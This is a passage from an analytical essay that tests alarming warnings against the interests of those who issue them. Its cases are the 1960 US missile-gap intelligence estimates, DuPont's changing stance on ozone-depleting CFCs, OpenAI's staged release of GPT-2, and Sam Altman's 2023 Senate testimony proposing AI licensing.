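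In February 1960, US intelligence agencies forecast for the first time how many missiles the Soviets would probably have on launchers (State Department, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, 1960). They expected 140 to 200 by mid-1961. Army and Navy intelligence leaned towards the bottom of that range, while the Air Force, the State Department and the Joint Staff leaned towards the top. For later years, the Air Force's forecast was above the majority's range. It predicted 640 launchers by mid-1963, when the majority expected 350 to 450.

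By August 1960 the agencies could no longer agree on a range. They drew up three hypothetical Soviet programmes, which appear in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, and each agency picked the one it found most likely. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, chose the one that reached 400 launchers by mid-1963. The Air Force chose 700, and the Army and Navy chose 200. The agencies attached 36 dissenting footnotes to the paper. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) give the figures for mid-1961 as 150 for Dulles, 200 for the Air Force, and 50 for the Army and Navy.

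The table sets the successive forecasts beside the number of launchers that the Soviet Union turned out to have, according to Parkinson and Potter.

| Date of estimate | Mid-1961: majority or CIA | Mid-1961: Air Force | Mid-1961: Army and Navy | Mid-1963: majority or CIA | Mid-1963: Air Force | Mid-1963: Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | low end of range | 350–450 | 640 | no separate figure |
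| August 1960 | 150 | 200 | 50 | 400 | 700 | 200 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | at least 120 | "a few" | 150–300 | 550 | 100–200 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | about 50 | with majority | 75–125 | about 250 | with majority |
| **In fact** | **4** | **4** | **4** | **91** | **91** | **91** |

The sharp fall in September 1961 followed new satellite photographs. In the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), the agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 launchers and expected little increase in the following months. It actually had four, though counts vary a little, and the Arms Control Association lists only two in place at the end of 1960. The United States never had fewer ICBMs than the Soviet Union during the supposed gap.

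In August 1960 the Air Force's forecast of Soviet launchers for mid-1961 was four times that of the Army and Navy, and its forecast for mid-1963 was three and a half times theirs. In June 1961 it was the only agency to forecast as far ahead as 1966, for which it predicted 1,450. After the photographs had persuaded every other agency, the Air Force still predicted about 250 launchers for mid-1963. The actual number fell within the majority's new range of 75 to 125.

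### How much the Air Force's interest explains

The Air Force had an obvious stake in the estimates. Two months after the large overestimate of December 1957, it asked for its own ICBM force. The U.S. Air Force's *ICBM Force Objectives* (1958) set out a build-up from 10 Atlas missiles to 90, with other types under development, and called the number of missiles "a firm requirement". Air Force generals spoke publicly of a Soviet Union able to destroy America's retaliatory forces, and influential senators backed them. Parkinson and Potter write that the footnotes of August 1960 supported the short-term interests of the individual services. The episode has become a standard American example of threat inflation.

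But the errors in the table are hard to explain by interest alone. The CIA had no missiles to buy, yet its August 1960 estimate for mid-1961 was nearly 38 times too high. The State Department had none to buy either, and it leaned towards the Air Force's view. In the February 1960 estimate, the Air Force's figure of 185 for mid-1961 was within the range that everybody else had accepted. The whole intelligence community shared most of the exaggeration for that date, and the Air Force added some of its own.

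The low estimates are no easier to explain by self-interest. A small Soviet force weakened the Air Force's claim on the budget, which suited its rivals. But the Navy was developing Polaris, a submarine-launched missile whose best selling point was that a surprise attack on American bases could not destroy it. A large Soviet missile force would have strengthened the case for Polaris, yet the Navy estimated low. The Army's intelligence branch also argued for small numbers, while two retired Army commanders, Matthew Ridgway and Maxwell Taylor, joined those warning of a gap because they thought Eisenhower had neglected conventional forces. *Power couple* (Canellos, 2010) lists them among a crowd of people with "axes to grind", along with the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun, who wanted money for his programme, and two senators who wanted to be president. Someone who looked hard enough could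 find an interest behind any number between 4 and 700.

The Air Force also kept evidence to itself, which counts more against it. By early 1960 it had a long list of suspected launch sites and had used it to brief the heads of the other agencies, but it had not given the data to the joint committee of missile analysts. The committee's chairman, an Air Force colonel, had to demand the list from his own service. That spring a working group reviewed about 95 suspected places and confirmed only one, the test range at Tyuratam, which everybody already knew about. It classed four others as possible and none as probable. A listener who applied Milgrom's reasoning about furnace salesmen and assumed that the undisclosed evidence was weak would have been right.

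The Air Force also reasoned in a way that almost guaranteed a high estimate. Major General James Walsh, its head of intelligence, agreed with the majority that the Soviets were not running a crash programme. But he disagreed about their aims. He thought they wanted "decisive military superiority", and he worked out how many missiles that would require. Because he started from supposed Soviet aims, a lack of missile sightings could not lower his estimate. The majority reasoned partly in this way too. In August 1960 they admitted that they had no direct evidence of the rate of production and had relied partly on Soviet strategic ideas and on what a Soviet planner might want the missiles to do.

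### Missing evidence, Soviet boasts and an election

Nobody could find any launch sites away from the test range. The agencies knew that a large missile force would be hard to hide. CIA analysts used information from American contractors to estimate that 500 operational missiles would require up to half a million construction workers and many factories, and they saw no sign of such an effort. But U-2 spy planes had not photographed large parts of the Soviet Union, and the flights stopped after the Soviets shot one down in May 1960. The analysts therefore decided, as Stoertz put it, that an absence of firm evidence did not mean an absence of missiles.

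This was half right. Army intelligence objected in a footnote in August 1960 that much of the direct evidence was negative, and that throwing it out as insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation". Some simple arithmetic supports the Army. Suppose there had been 160 launchers, grouped in eights, which was the size of complex that the agencies later used in their calculations. That makes 20 complexes. If the photographs had covered only a tenth of the places where complexes might be, and the Soviets had scattered them at random, the chance of missing all 20 would have been 0.9 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 12 percent. With a quarter of the places covered it would have been about 0.3 percent. With a single complex to find, the figures would have been 90 and 75 percent. So an unsuccessful search was poor evidence against a handful of launchers and rather good evidence against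 hundreds. (The real sites were not random and the photographs were not perfect, so these odds only illustrate the point.)

The CIA's analysts had another reason for their figure. The Soviets kept testing their first ICBM, which the Americans called the SS-6, and the analysts saw no sign of another ICBM, so they assumed the Soviets meant to deploy it widely. But the SS-6 was a poor weapon, because its very cold fuel could not stay in the missile for long and it needed enormous support facilities. The agencies later concluded that around 1958 the Soviet leaders had decided to build only a few and wait for a better model. British analysts had much the same raw intelligence but made different assumptions, and their ICBM estimates were closer, though they did rather badly on shorter-range missiles.

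Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted the estimates, was uneasy about making them. In a note he dictated in February 1961, he called the evidence on production and deployment "fragmentary and equivocal" and said the agencies would have declined to give numbers for a less important weapon. They felt they had no choice because this one was the greatest threat to the country. People who estimate the probability of human extinction from AI are in much the same position, with less evidence.

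The Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, was the best-placed witness to his country's missile programme, and he lied about it. In February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had organised the mass production of ICBMs, and he later boasted that its factories turned out missiles like sausages. When his son asked why he said such things, he answered that the number of missiles mattered little and that "the important thing was that Americans believed in our power." American analysts partly believed him, and in June 1959 two of the CIA's leading missile analysts wrote a paper that accepted mass production as a fact. They knew he was a propagandist, but he was also in charge of the missiles, and his claims matched their fears.

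John F. Kennedy, then a senator, campaigned for the presidency in 1960 on the claim that Eisenhower had let the Soviets get ahead. *Missile Gap*, a short encyclopedia entry by the historian Christopher Preble, describes how Eisenhower told the public there was no gap and many people did not believe him. He could not publish his best evidence, which came from secret flights over the Soviet Union. The earlier exaggeration also hurt him. When his officials presented lower figures in January 1960 and explained that they now estimated what the Soviets would probably do, Senator Lyndon Johnson opened a hearing by promising to find out why "the yardstick" had changed. Dulles spent the day under hostile questioning. An agency that corrects an inflated estimate can easily look as though it is bending the truth to please its superiors.

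It is less clear whether Kennedy deceived anyone. In *Of myths and missiles*, Day refutes the story that Kennedy was uninformed until he took office, since Dulles briefed him in July 1960. But in the estimate the agencies adopted the following month, Dulles himself still expected 400 Soviet launchers by 1963. Kennedy had official figures that supported alarm, and he preferred the Air Force's, which were more alarming. He need not have known the truth, because an ambitious man could choose a respectable figure from a range of honest estimates, much as security vendors could choose from wildly different totals for cybercrime.

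Kennedy certainly gained from the alarm. Preble (2004), in *John F. Kennedy and the Missile Gap*, argues that Kennedy largely owed his victory to his skill in exploiting the fear, and that his administration kept the myth alive to justify a military build-up. Within months of his inauguration, Congress had approved two additions to the defence budget, which together raised it by more than 15 percent. The missile gap cannot account for the whole increase, because a crisis over Berlin in the summer of 1961 gave him another reason to ask for money. Still, his administration did not tell the public that America was far ahead until October 1961, when those who had raised the alarm had already received most of the benefit.

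Belief in the missile gap ended because better evidence came in. Corona, a satellite programme run jointly by the CIA and the Air Force, returned its first usable photographs in August 1960. It first photographed an ICBM site that December, and by the following summer its pictures had revealed two complexes under construction for a new missile. In May 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who was spying for the CIA and the British, reported that the gap was a hoax. He added that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles, and it did pass a thousand launchers by the end of the decade. That is a reason to be careful about calling the danger imaginary, since the Soviets had the weapon and wanted more of it. The alarmists were wrong about how many missiles the Soviets had and how soon they would have more, and the funding depended on those questions.

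### The ozone layer and DuPont

The ozone alarm began with two chemists who had nothing to sell. In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, at the University of California, Irvine, published a paper in *Nature* about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then used in spray cans, refrigerators and air conditioners. CFCs are useful because they hardly react with anything. For the same reason nothing in the lower air destroys them, and over decades they drift up into the stratosphere. There, Molina and Rowland argued, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms, which attack ozone in two steps:

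Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can start again, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of molecules of ozone. The ozone layer absorbs most of the sun's ultraviolet light, so a thinner layer would lead to more skin cancer. In 1974 the loss of ozone was a prediction from laboratory chemistry, and nobody had measured any.

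DuPont had sold CFCs since the 1930s under the name Freon, and it supplied about half of the American market and about a quarter of the world's. CFCs mattered much more to the division that made them than to the company as a whole. Even in 1987, CFC sales of about $600 million were only about 2 percent of DuPont's revenue. At first, the company publicly doubted the theory and wanted no restrictions until researchers had tested it. But it told Congress in 1974, and newspaper readers in 1975, that it would stop making the compounds if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health.

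A promise of this kind commits a company to little when the company also decides what counts as reputable evidence. Even so, DuPont took a risk by making it so publicly, since people could quote it, as they later did. DuPont also funded atmospheric research and a search for substitutes, so it was not simply stalling.

The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency proposed to cap production for the remaining uses, and the industry organised against it. DuPont was a leading member of the new lobby, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, which brought the few manufacturers together with hundreds of companies that used the gases. Olson's theory would predict this coalition, since the manufacturers had the most at stake and the users made up most of the membership. The Alliance argued that the science was uncertain, that action by one country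 would be futile, and that a cap would hurt American business. The Reagan administration did not adopt the proposal. At about the same time, DuPont wound down its work on substitutes, which would cost several times as much as CFCs and which nobody would buy without regulation.

For a few years the evidence seemed to support the doubters. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences forecast that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16 percent of the ozone layer if emissions continued at the same rate. As chemists revised their measurements of the reactions, the academy lowered its forecast to between 5 and 9 percent in 1982 and between 2 and 4 percent in 1984. A fair-minded reader in 1984 could have thought that Molina and Rowland had identified a real but modest problem and that DuPont had been sensible to ask for patience.

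In May 1985, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about 40 percent since the 1960s. They had measured it from the ground with an instrument designed in the 1920s. An American satellite had recorded equally low values, but NASA's processing had flagged them as probable errors. The loss was worse than the alarm of 1974 had suggested, and no model had forecast anything like it, because the models left out reactions that take place on the surface of ice clouds in the polar winter.

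In September 1986, the Alliance announced that it would support international limits on the growth of CFC production, and within days DuPont changed its position and called for worldwide limits. DuPont also said that substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. A year later, in Montreal, governments agreed to freeze CFC production and then halve it by the end of the century.

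Three US senators reminded DuPont of its old promise and asked it to stop producing CFCs. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, refused in a letter of 4 March 1988, saying that the evidence did not point to a need for dramatic cuts. On 15 March an international panel of more than a hundred scientists, organised by NASA, reported that ozone had also thinned over the populated latitudes of the northern hemisphere, by 1.7 to 3 percent between 1969 and 1986. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs completely.

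### Why DuPont changed its mind

James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe, in a 1997 article called *There's Money in the Air*, read the change as regulatory strategy. CFCs had become a commodity with thin profits, and several other companies could make them equally well. The substitutes were harder to make, and only a few large chemical companies had the research and capital to do it. An international limit on CFCs would force customers to switch. If, to take invented numbers, a rule halved the quantity of refrigerant people bought but the new product sold for four times the price, the seller's revenue would double. DuPont also had reason to fear a law that applied only in the United States, like the ban on spray cans, which had left its European rivals free to carry on. A treaty would bind them too. Maxwell and Briscoe also give weight to the political effect of the ozone hole and to the threat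 of American regulation.

Richard Benedick, who led the American delegation, later said that European negotiators had suspected the United States of using an environmental scare to help its chemical companies, which they thought secretly had substitutes ready. On this view, DuPont was the bootlegger and the environmental groups were the Baptists.

But Edward Parson, who published a history of the ozone negotiations in 2003, doubts that DuPont had a secret lead. DuPont and its competitors had known of the likely substitutes since the 1970s, and its British rival ICI had one of the main replacements on the market about as early as DuPont did. DuPont also faced years of toxicity testing and large spending on new plants, with no guarantee that customers would buy the new chemicals. Many customers switched to something else entirely, such as water-based cleaners or hydrocarbons.

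The timing is also a problem. If DuPont had worked out by 1986 that a phase-out would be profitable, it is hard to see why its chairman was still arguing against one in March 1988. He reversed himself within three weeks, and the main change in that time was new evidence, which is how a company following the science would behave. Fear of liability may also have pushed DuPont to reverse. It had promised in print to stop production if the evidence showed harm, and a jury in a future skin cancer case would have heard about that promise. With 98 percent of its revenue coming from other products, DuPont had far more to lose from such a case than from closing a few plants.

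The strategic reading seems to me too strong as an explanation of the final decision. It seems more persuasive about 1986, when DuPont asked for limits that would raise the value of its research but keep CFCs on sale for many years.

After the panel reported, a complete ban was probably coming anyway, and a company that expects a ban benefits from being seen to lead it. The motives are hard to separate because by then any of them would have led to the same decision.

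### What settled the two disputes

None of this bears on whether CFCs destroy ozone. In August and September 1987, while diplomats prepared for Montreal, NASA flew an ER-2, a civilian version of the U-2, from southern Chile into the ozone hole. Its instruments measured ozone and chlorine monoxide (the ClO in the equations above) along the same path. Where the aircraft entered the hole, chlorine monoxide rose sharply and ozone fell. If natural air movements had caused the hole, as some scientists had proposed, there would have been no reason to expect this pattern.

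Later international assessments, which the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme publish every few years, confirmed that chlorine and bromine from human products were the main cause. The 1991 assessment found losses over the middle latitudes in summer as well as winter. The 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, if countries keep to the treaty. In 2009, Paul Newman and colleagues at NASA estimated what would have happened if CFC production had kept growing. In their model, two thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065.

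Someone who judged only by the speaker's gain would have treated the Air Force in 1960 and DuPont in 1988 alike, and would have been wrong about one of them. Of the five tests, the outside check did the most to settle both cases. Even the Air Force, a party to the dispute, helped run the satellites whose photographs refuted its claim. The check still worked because other people could examine the photographs and repeat the measurements, and because the results could have gone against whoever paid for them.

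For twelve years DuPont profited from doubt. Much like the Air Force, it treated what nobody had yet measured as support for its own side. The chemistry stayed the same throughout, but DuPont's interest changed when regulation began to look profitable, or at least unavoidable. CFC-12, one of the two gases that Molina and Rowland wrote about, lasts for about a century in the atmosphere, so much of what DuPont sold while asking for more evidence is still there.

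## OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 in 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 and broke with the field's custom by declining to publish it. OpenAI was then a nonprofit research laboratory with no product on sale. It had trained GPT-2 to predict the next word using text from 8 million web pages, and the model could continue a few typed lines for a page or more. Given an opening about scientists who find English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, GPT-2 continued the story with an invented evolutionary biologist from the University of La Paz who investigates them.

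### What OpenAI said and what the press printed

In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it made the decision because it was worried that people would use such models to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate spam and abusive posts. The worry was mainly about volume, since a model might let one person cheaply produce thousands of fake news stories.

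OpenAI openly described the model's faults in its announcement. GPT-2 repeated itself, sometimes described fires burning under water, and produced reasonable text only about half the time even on familiar subjects such as Brexit. OpenAI called its decision an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It also acknowledged that other researchers had the skill to reproduce the model.

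The phrase "too dangerous to release" does not appear in the announcement. It came from headlines such as Cockburn's *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (2019), published in the Independent the next day, and TechRadar's *AI news writing system deemed too dangerous to release*. These headlines presented a guess about what other people might do with the model as a judgment about the model itself. IEEE Spectrum's *For centuries people dreamed of a machine that can produce language* later described the media reaction as overblown, and much of the coverage would qualify as criti-hype.

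OpenAI was partly responsible for this coverage, because it had let several journalists try the full model before the announcement. A company can benefit from headlines that make a stronger claim than it made itself.

### Staged release and the copies

In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its decision again in six months. In May it adopted what it called staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time and looking for misuse after each. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the episode, describes the small model released in February as the first stage, though the original announcement had not mentioned stages.

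The table gives the size of each version in parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The last column shows how credible readers found each version's news stories in a study discussed below.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | Credibility, 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | not tested |
| May | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
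| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | 6.91 |

OpenAI released the full model on 5 November, according to Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019). By then outsiders had already built their own. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, trained a model of the same size that spring. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he estimated that he had spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money. Google gave him free time on its specialised chips, which was the expensive part. He planned to publish the model on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to, but decided against it after talking to other researchers.

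Two master's students at Brown University did publish their version of GPT-2, in late August. Google again supplied the computing, which Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues valued at about $50,000 in *OpenGPT-2*. The students had never worked on language models before. Their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's on most of the datasets they tried. Leahy had to guess at some of OpenAI's training methods and did not claim that his model was as good as OpenAI's. The Brown team argued that withholding the model could not stop determined people, and that defenders needed large models to recognise the text such models produce.

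Anyone who wanted a model of GPT-2's full size could get one more than two months before OpenAI released its own. In August OpenAI said it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Shevlane points out in *Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, that staged release could gain time only if those groups also held back. Several did, including the Allen Institute for AI with its own news-writing model, Grover. But AI researchers had no obligation to one another, and nearly everything they needed to replicate GPT-2 was already public.

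### What OpenAI found out

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain tested whether readers believed GPT-2's news stories. In their first experiment, for which a person picked the better samples, 72 percent of one group of readers judged the stories credible, compared with 83 percent for real New York Times articles.

They then removed the human editor, since someone flooding the internet with fake news would not have time to choose among stories. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, all from the first sentence of a Times article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed stray advertisements and similar text. For each model, 200 people read one story each and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, from 1 to 4. Kreps and McCain added up the three ratings and converted the total to a scale from 1 to 10. The full model's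 score of 6.91 corresponds to an average rating of about 3 out of 4.

Readers often explained away mistakes. Some suspected fake news, but none said they thought a machine had written the story. One reader, however, objected that a story from the 355-million-parameter model mentioned two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea.

The two largest models differed by 0.19 points, which was not statistically significant, and OpenAI gave this as a reason to release the full model. The argument makes sense if the only question is how much harm the last step adds. But a developer that always compares a new model with the one it has just released could reach almost any level of danger through small steps that each look harmless. OpenAI had also taken the earlier, larger step from 355 to 774 million parameters, which added 0.65 points.

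OpenAI also built a detector that could tell the full model's text from human writing about 95 percent of the time. But if only 100 of 10,000 articles on a website were written by a machine, a detector that was right about 95 percent of articles of either kind would flag 95 of the machine's articles and 495 human ones. About five in six of the flagged articles would be human-written. OpenAI thought a usable detector would need to be right at least 99.9 percent of the time. It also found that text from larger models was harder to detect, with a simple detector's accuracy falling from 88 percent on the smallest model to 74 percent on the largest.

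Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism showed that GPT-2 could be misused by training it further on four collections of extremist writing. It then produced propaganda that mostly kept to the ideology of its source. Grover, which can also detect machine-written text, recognised far less of this propaganda than of GPT-2's ordinary output.

OpenAI found hardly anyone trying to misuse GPT-2. Its staff watched forums with a history of spreading disinformation and found people discussing misuse, but no sign that anyone had written code for it. The people discussing it knew little about machine learning, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues thought press coverage had prompted it. If so, the alarm itself caused most of the interest in misuse that they could detect. They also concluded that the threat from less skilled people was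 less immediate than they had thought.

How much we can learn from a search that finds no misuse depends on where people looked. Searching public forums can turn up amateurs but is unlikely to reveal an intelligence service, and Solaiman and colleagues said they could not rule out misuse by governments.

### Publicity or rehearsal

Within a day of the announcement, some academics accused OpenAI of seeking attention. Howard's *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) described language researchers' reaction as largely negative, with some saying that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to attract media attention. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) said OpenAI had "catapulted itself into the public eye" that February.

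OpenAI had uses for the attention, because it was seeking both investment and staff. In March 2019, less than four weeks after the GPT-2 announcement, it set up a company, controlled by its nonprofit, that could take investors' money and pay them a return. Returns for the first investors were capped at 100 times what they put in. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. The February announcement also ended with an invitation to apply for jobs.

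The order of events is weaker evidence than it seems. An organisation can hardly design a new corporate structure in four weeks, so OpenAI must have been planning this one before it had any headlines. But an organisation about to look for investors has a particular reason to want publicity, so the earlier planning doesn't rule out that motive. In an internal email of June 2019, which became public in the US government's antitrust case against Google, Microsoft's chief technology officer worried that the company was years behind Google in training large models. On that evidence, Microsoft was buying technical ability, which GPT-2 would have demonstrated whether or not OpenAI published it. Nobody can say how much more OpenAI gained from the alarm than it would have from an ordinary release.

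OpenAI's defenders saw the decision as practice for later high-stakes releases. Jack Clark, then its policy director, told MIT Technology Review that AI researchers would one day need examples of how to handle such a release, and that they had to create some because none existed. Nearly a year before GPT-2, OpenAI had written in its charter that it expected safety concerns to reduce what it published, so it did not invent the policy for this model. However, a laboratory that hopes to sell its work also has commercial reasons to publish less. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, an essay published in The Gradient at the time, defended the decision by arguing that researchers have to consider how others will use what they release.

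Some observers accepted parts of both accounts. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought staged release was not very useful for a model so easy to copy, but might be valuable as a precedent. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". His view seems about right. He had little reason to flatter or attack OpenAI, since his own institute had done much the same with Grover.

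The precedent lasted for a while. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), by Irene Solaiman, who had led OpenAI's own report, still lists staged release among the options for developers. It also gives an example of the method failing. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only through a hosted service, but the model leaked 12 days later.

### Cost and outside checks

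OpenAI lost very little by withholding GPT-2. It had no product, so it lost no sales, and it had published a paper that described the method, so it still got the scientific credit. The main drawback was that the decision irritated other researchers. OpenAI would have lost no more by raising an alarm it didn't believe, so the decision is weak evidence of what it believed. Its hedges are somewhat better evidence. If OpenAI had wanted to cause as much alarm as possible, it would hardly have admitted to doubts about the decision, and it would have had no reason to report nine months later that it had found almost no misuse.

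The outside checks were better evidence than what OpenAI gave up by withholding the model, but OpenAI arranged them. It chose the four universities and institutes that studied the full model. Its standard agreement required partners to submit a manuscript to OpenAI 30 days before sending it to a publisher and to wait for written approval, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. Two of the outside researchers, Kreps and McCain, were also co-authors of OpenAI's report. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), from researchers at Stanford, proposed that a neutral board decide who gets early access, partly because testers may fear losing it if they publish something unflattering. Copies of GPT-2 reduced this problem, because from late August anyone who distrusted the results could run similar experiments on the Brown University copy.

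The partners found that GPT-2 wrote believable text, but they could not test whether people would use it to deceive the public on a large scale. That depended on how many people wanted to and whether using a model was cheaper than hiring writers.

The absence of large-scale misuse during those nine months does not show that OpenAI's warning was dishonest. If OpenAI had put the chance of such misuse in that period at 10 percent, it would have had a 90 percent expectation of seeing none, so seeing none is no evidence that it secretly put the chance at zero. A fairer criticism would be that OpenAI gave no probability and no date. A warning that something might happen at some point can never be proved wrong, so its author gets no credit for accuracy either.

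In 2024 Clark, who had by then helped to found Anthropic, compared the decision to trading in financial markets, where someone can be right about what will happen and still have little chance of getting the timing right (quoted in Willison, *GPT-2 five years later*, 2024). Events give him some support. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had shut down five covert influence operations that were using its later, much stronger models. The misuse it had predicted was by then real, but the models did not seem to have helped any of the operations reach many more people.

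### The precedent in 2026

Critics brought up GPT-2 again in April 2026, when Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson argues in *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, published in The Straits Times, that AI companies use fear to sell. She writes that OpenAI held GPT-2 back "because it was too dangerous", then released it, "and nothing happened" except that people became more curious about OpenAI. Her account follows the 2019 headline instead of what OpenAI wrote, and so presents a hedged worry as a confident prediction that failed.

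The comparison has some merit even with the quotation corrected. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Clark all co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement before they founded Anthropic, so they knew from experience how much attention a withheld model attracts. Anthropic also had far more to gain in 2026 than OpenAI did in 2019, because it had customers to win and, as Olson notes, a share sale in prospect.

But GPT-2 is a poor guide to whether Anthropic's later warning was true. In 2019 OpenAI predicted how other people would behave, which no test of the model could have confirmed. The people who maintain an operating system, however, can check a claim that a model has found a flaw in it. Olson concedes that Anthropic's warning is hard to judge without access to the model.

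## OpenAI's call for licensing in 2023 and its later lobbying

When OpenAI withheld GPT-2, it had nothing to sell, and hardly anyone in government was paying attention. By the spring of 2023, ChatGPT had made it the best-known AI company in the world, and senators wanted its advice. When a company warns the public of a danger and also tells legislators what to do about it, its warnings can be compared with its advice. For OpenAI, that comparison runs from a paper it wrote for EU officials in 2022 to its call for mandatory American rules in September 2026.

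### What Altman asked the Senate for

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee on 16 May 2023, alongside Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and a critic of the industry. Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) shows Altman being less alarming than his reputation would suggest. Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier description of superhuman machine intelligence as "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", suggested that he might have been thinking of jobs, and asked for his biggest nightmare. Altman talked about jobs and said he was optimistic. He said he feared the industry would "cause significant harm to the world" only after Marcus told the senators that Altman had not named his worst fear. Altman added that "if this technology goes wrong, it can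 go quite wrong".

He needed prompting, which suggests that he had not come to spread as much alarm as possible. He spoke more readily about elections, where he worried that models could manipulate voters individually.

Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three rules in plain English. Altman proposed a new agency to license any project "above a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to take the licence away. He also wanted audits by independent experts and tests that a model must pass before release, including one of whether it could copy itself and escape. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the threshold for licensing should fall, Altman said the easiest measure was the amount of computing that went into a model, but he preferred a threshold based on what a model could do, such as change people's beliefs or behaviour, or help create new biological agents.

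Developers below the licensing threshold would have faced lighter rules or none. Altman said the pressure should be "on us", on Google and on the few other leaders, and he warned against burdens that OpenAI could handle but a smaller company could not. Marcus agreed and warned of regulatory capture if only big companies could meet the requirements.

The exemption addresses part of that worry by protecting a start-up while it is small. But the start-up must comply once it catches up with the leaders, which is when those leaders would most like to be rid of it. How much this matters depends on the rule. If compliance cost $5 million, it would add 5 percent to the expenses of a company spending $100 million to train a model, and few challengers would give up over that. A licence is different because an agency can refuse to grant it, as the Civil Aeronautics Board refused new airlines for decades.

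Altman also told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licences for the much more powerful systems of the future, not for "what these models are capable of today". GPT-4, which OpenAI was then selling, would not have needed one. Asked about the concentration of the industry, he said there was some benefit in having few companies at the frontier, because regulators would have fewer to watch, but that there must be enough to give consumers a choice. A suspicious reader could read these answers as a case for a cartel, but Marcus, who had no frontier model to protect, also wanted an agency and a safety review before release, while IBM, much bigger and older than OpenAI, opposed a new agency and wanted rules for particular uses of AI.

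### One sentence about extinction

Two weeks later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies. Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

The statement's first list of signatories had more than 350 names. Some signatories built models for a living, but others worked at universities. Undark, a science magazine, mentions hundreds who described themselves as AI scientists, along with a member of Congress and a former state supreme court justice. Geoffrey Hinton, the first name on the list, had left Google that month, and Yoshua Bengio, the second, was a professor in Montreal. Job titles don't reliably separate the interested signatories from the disinterested, because a professor can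 own shares or consult for a company, and an engineer at a developer can be indifferent to its share price. Still, so many signatories had no company to promote that the companies' interests cannot explain the statement as a whole, though they might explain why the executives signed.

The sentence contained no request for a law, no deadline and no commitments, so the executives who signed it gave up almost nothing by doing so.

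Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, criticised the statement on extinction risk in Undark. He thought most signatories were sincere, but he asked what action to "mitigate the risk of extinction" would involve. He guessed it would mean vague white papers, workshops and donations to friendly laboratories, which would cost the industry far less than dealing with bias, surveillance and lost jobs. He also noted that Altman had recently threatened to leave Europe if its rules became too burdensome, though Altman withdrew the threat within days. Calo's guess about cost looks right for the statement but wrong for Altman's testimony, because a licence that an agency can revoke could cost a company far more than workshops would.

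Others thought OpenAI wanted licensing to protect itself from competitors. An AI researcher writing in The Conversation quoted Emad Mostaque, who then ran the image-generation company Stability AI, as saying that licences "are a kinda moat", meaning a barrier that protects a business from competitors. Competitors could already copy much of what OpenAI had done, because the methods were public. A leaked memo, supposedly from Google, said that neither Google nor OpenAI had a moat. The argument is that government licensing might give OpenAI the protection that its engineering could not.

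That October, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of trying to capture AI regulation. Andrew Ng, who had helped found Google's main AI laboratory, said some large companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they did not want to compete with freely available models. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, complained that the people calling for action were among the few who could take it.

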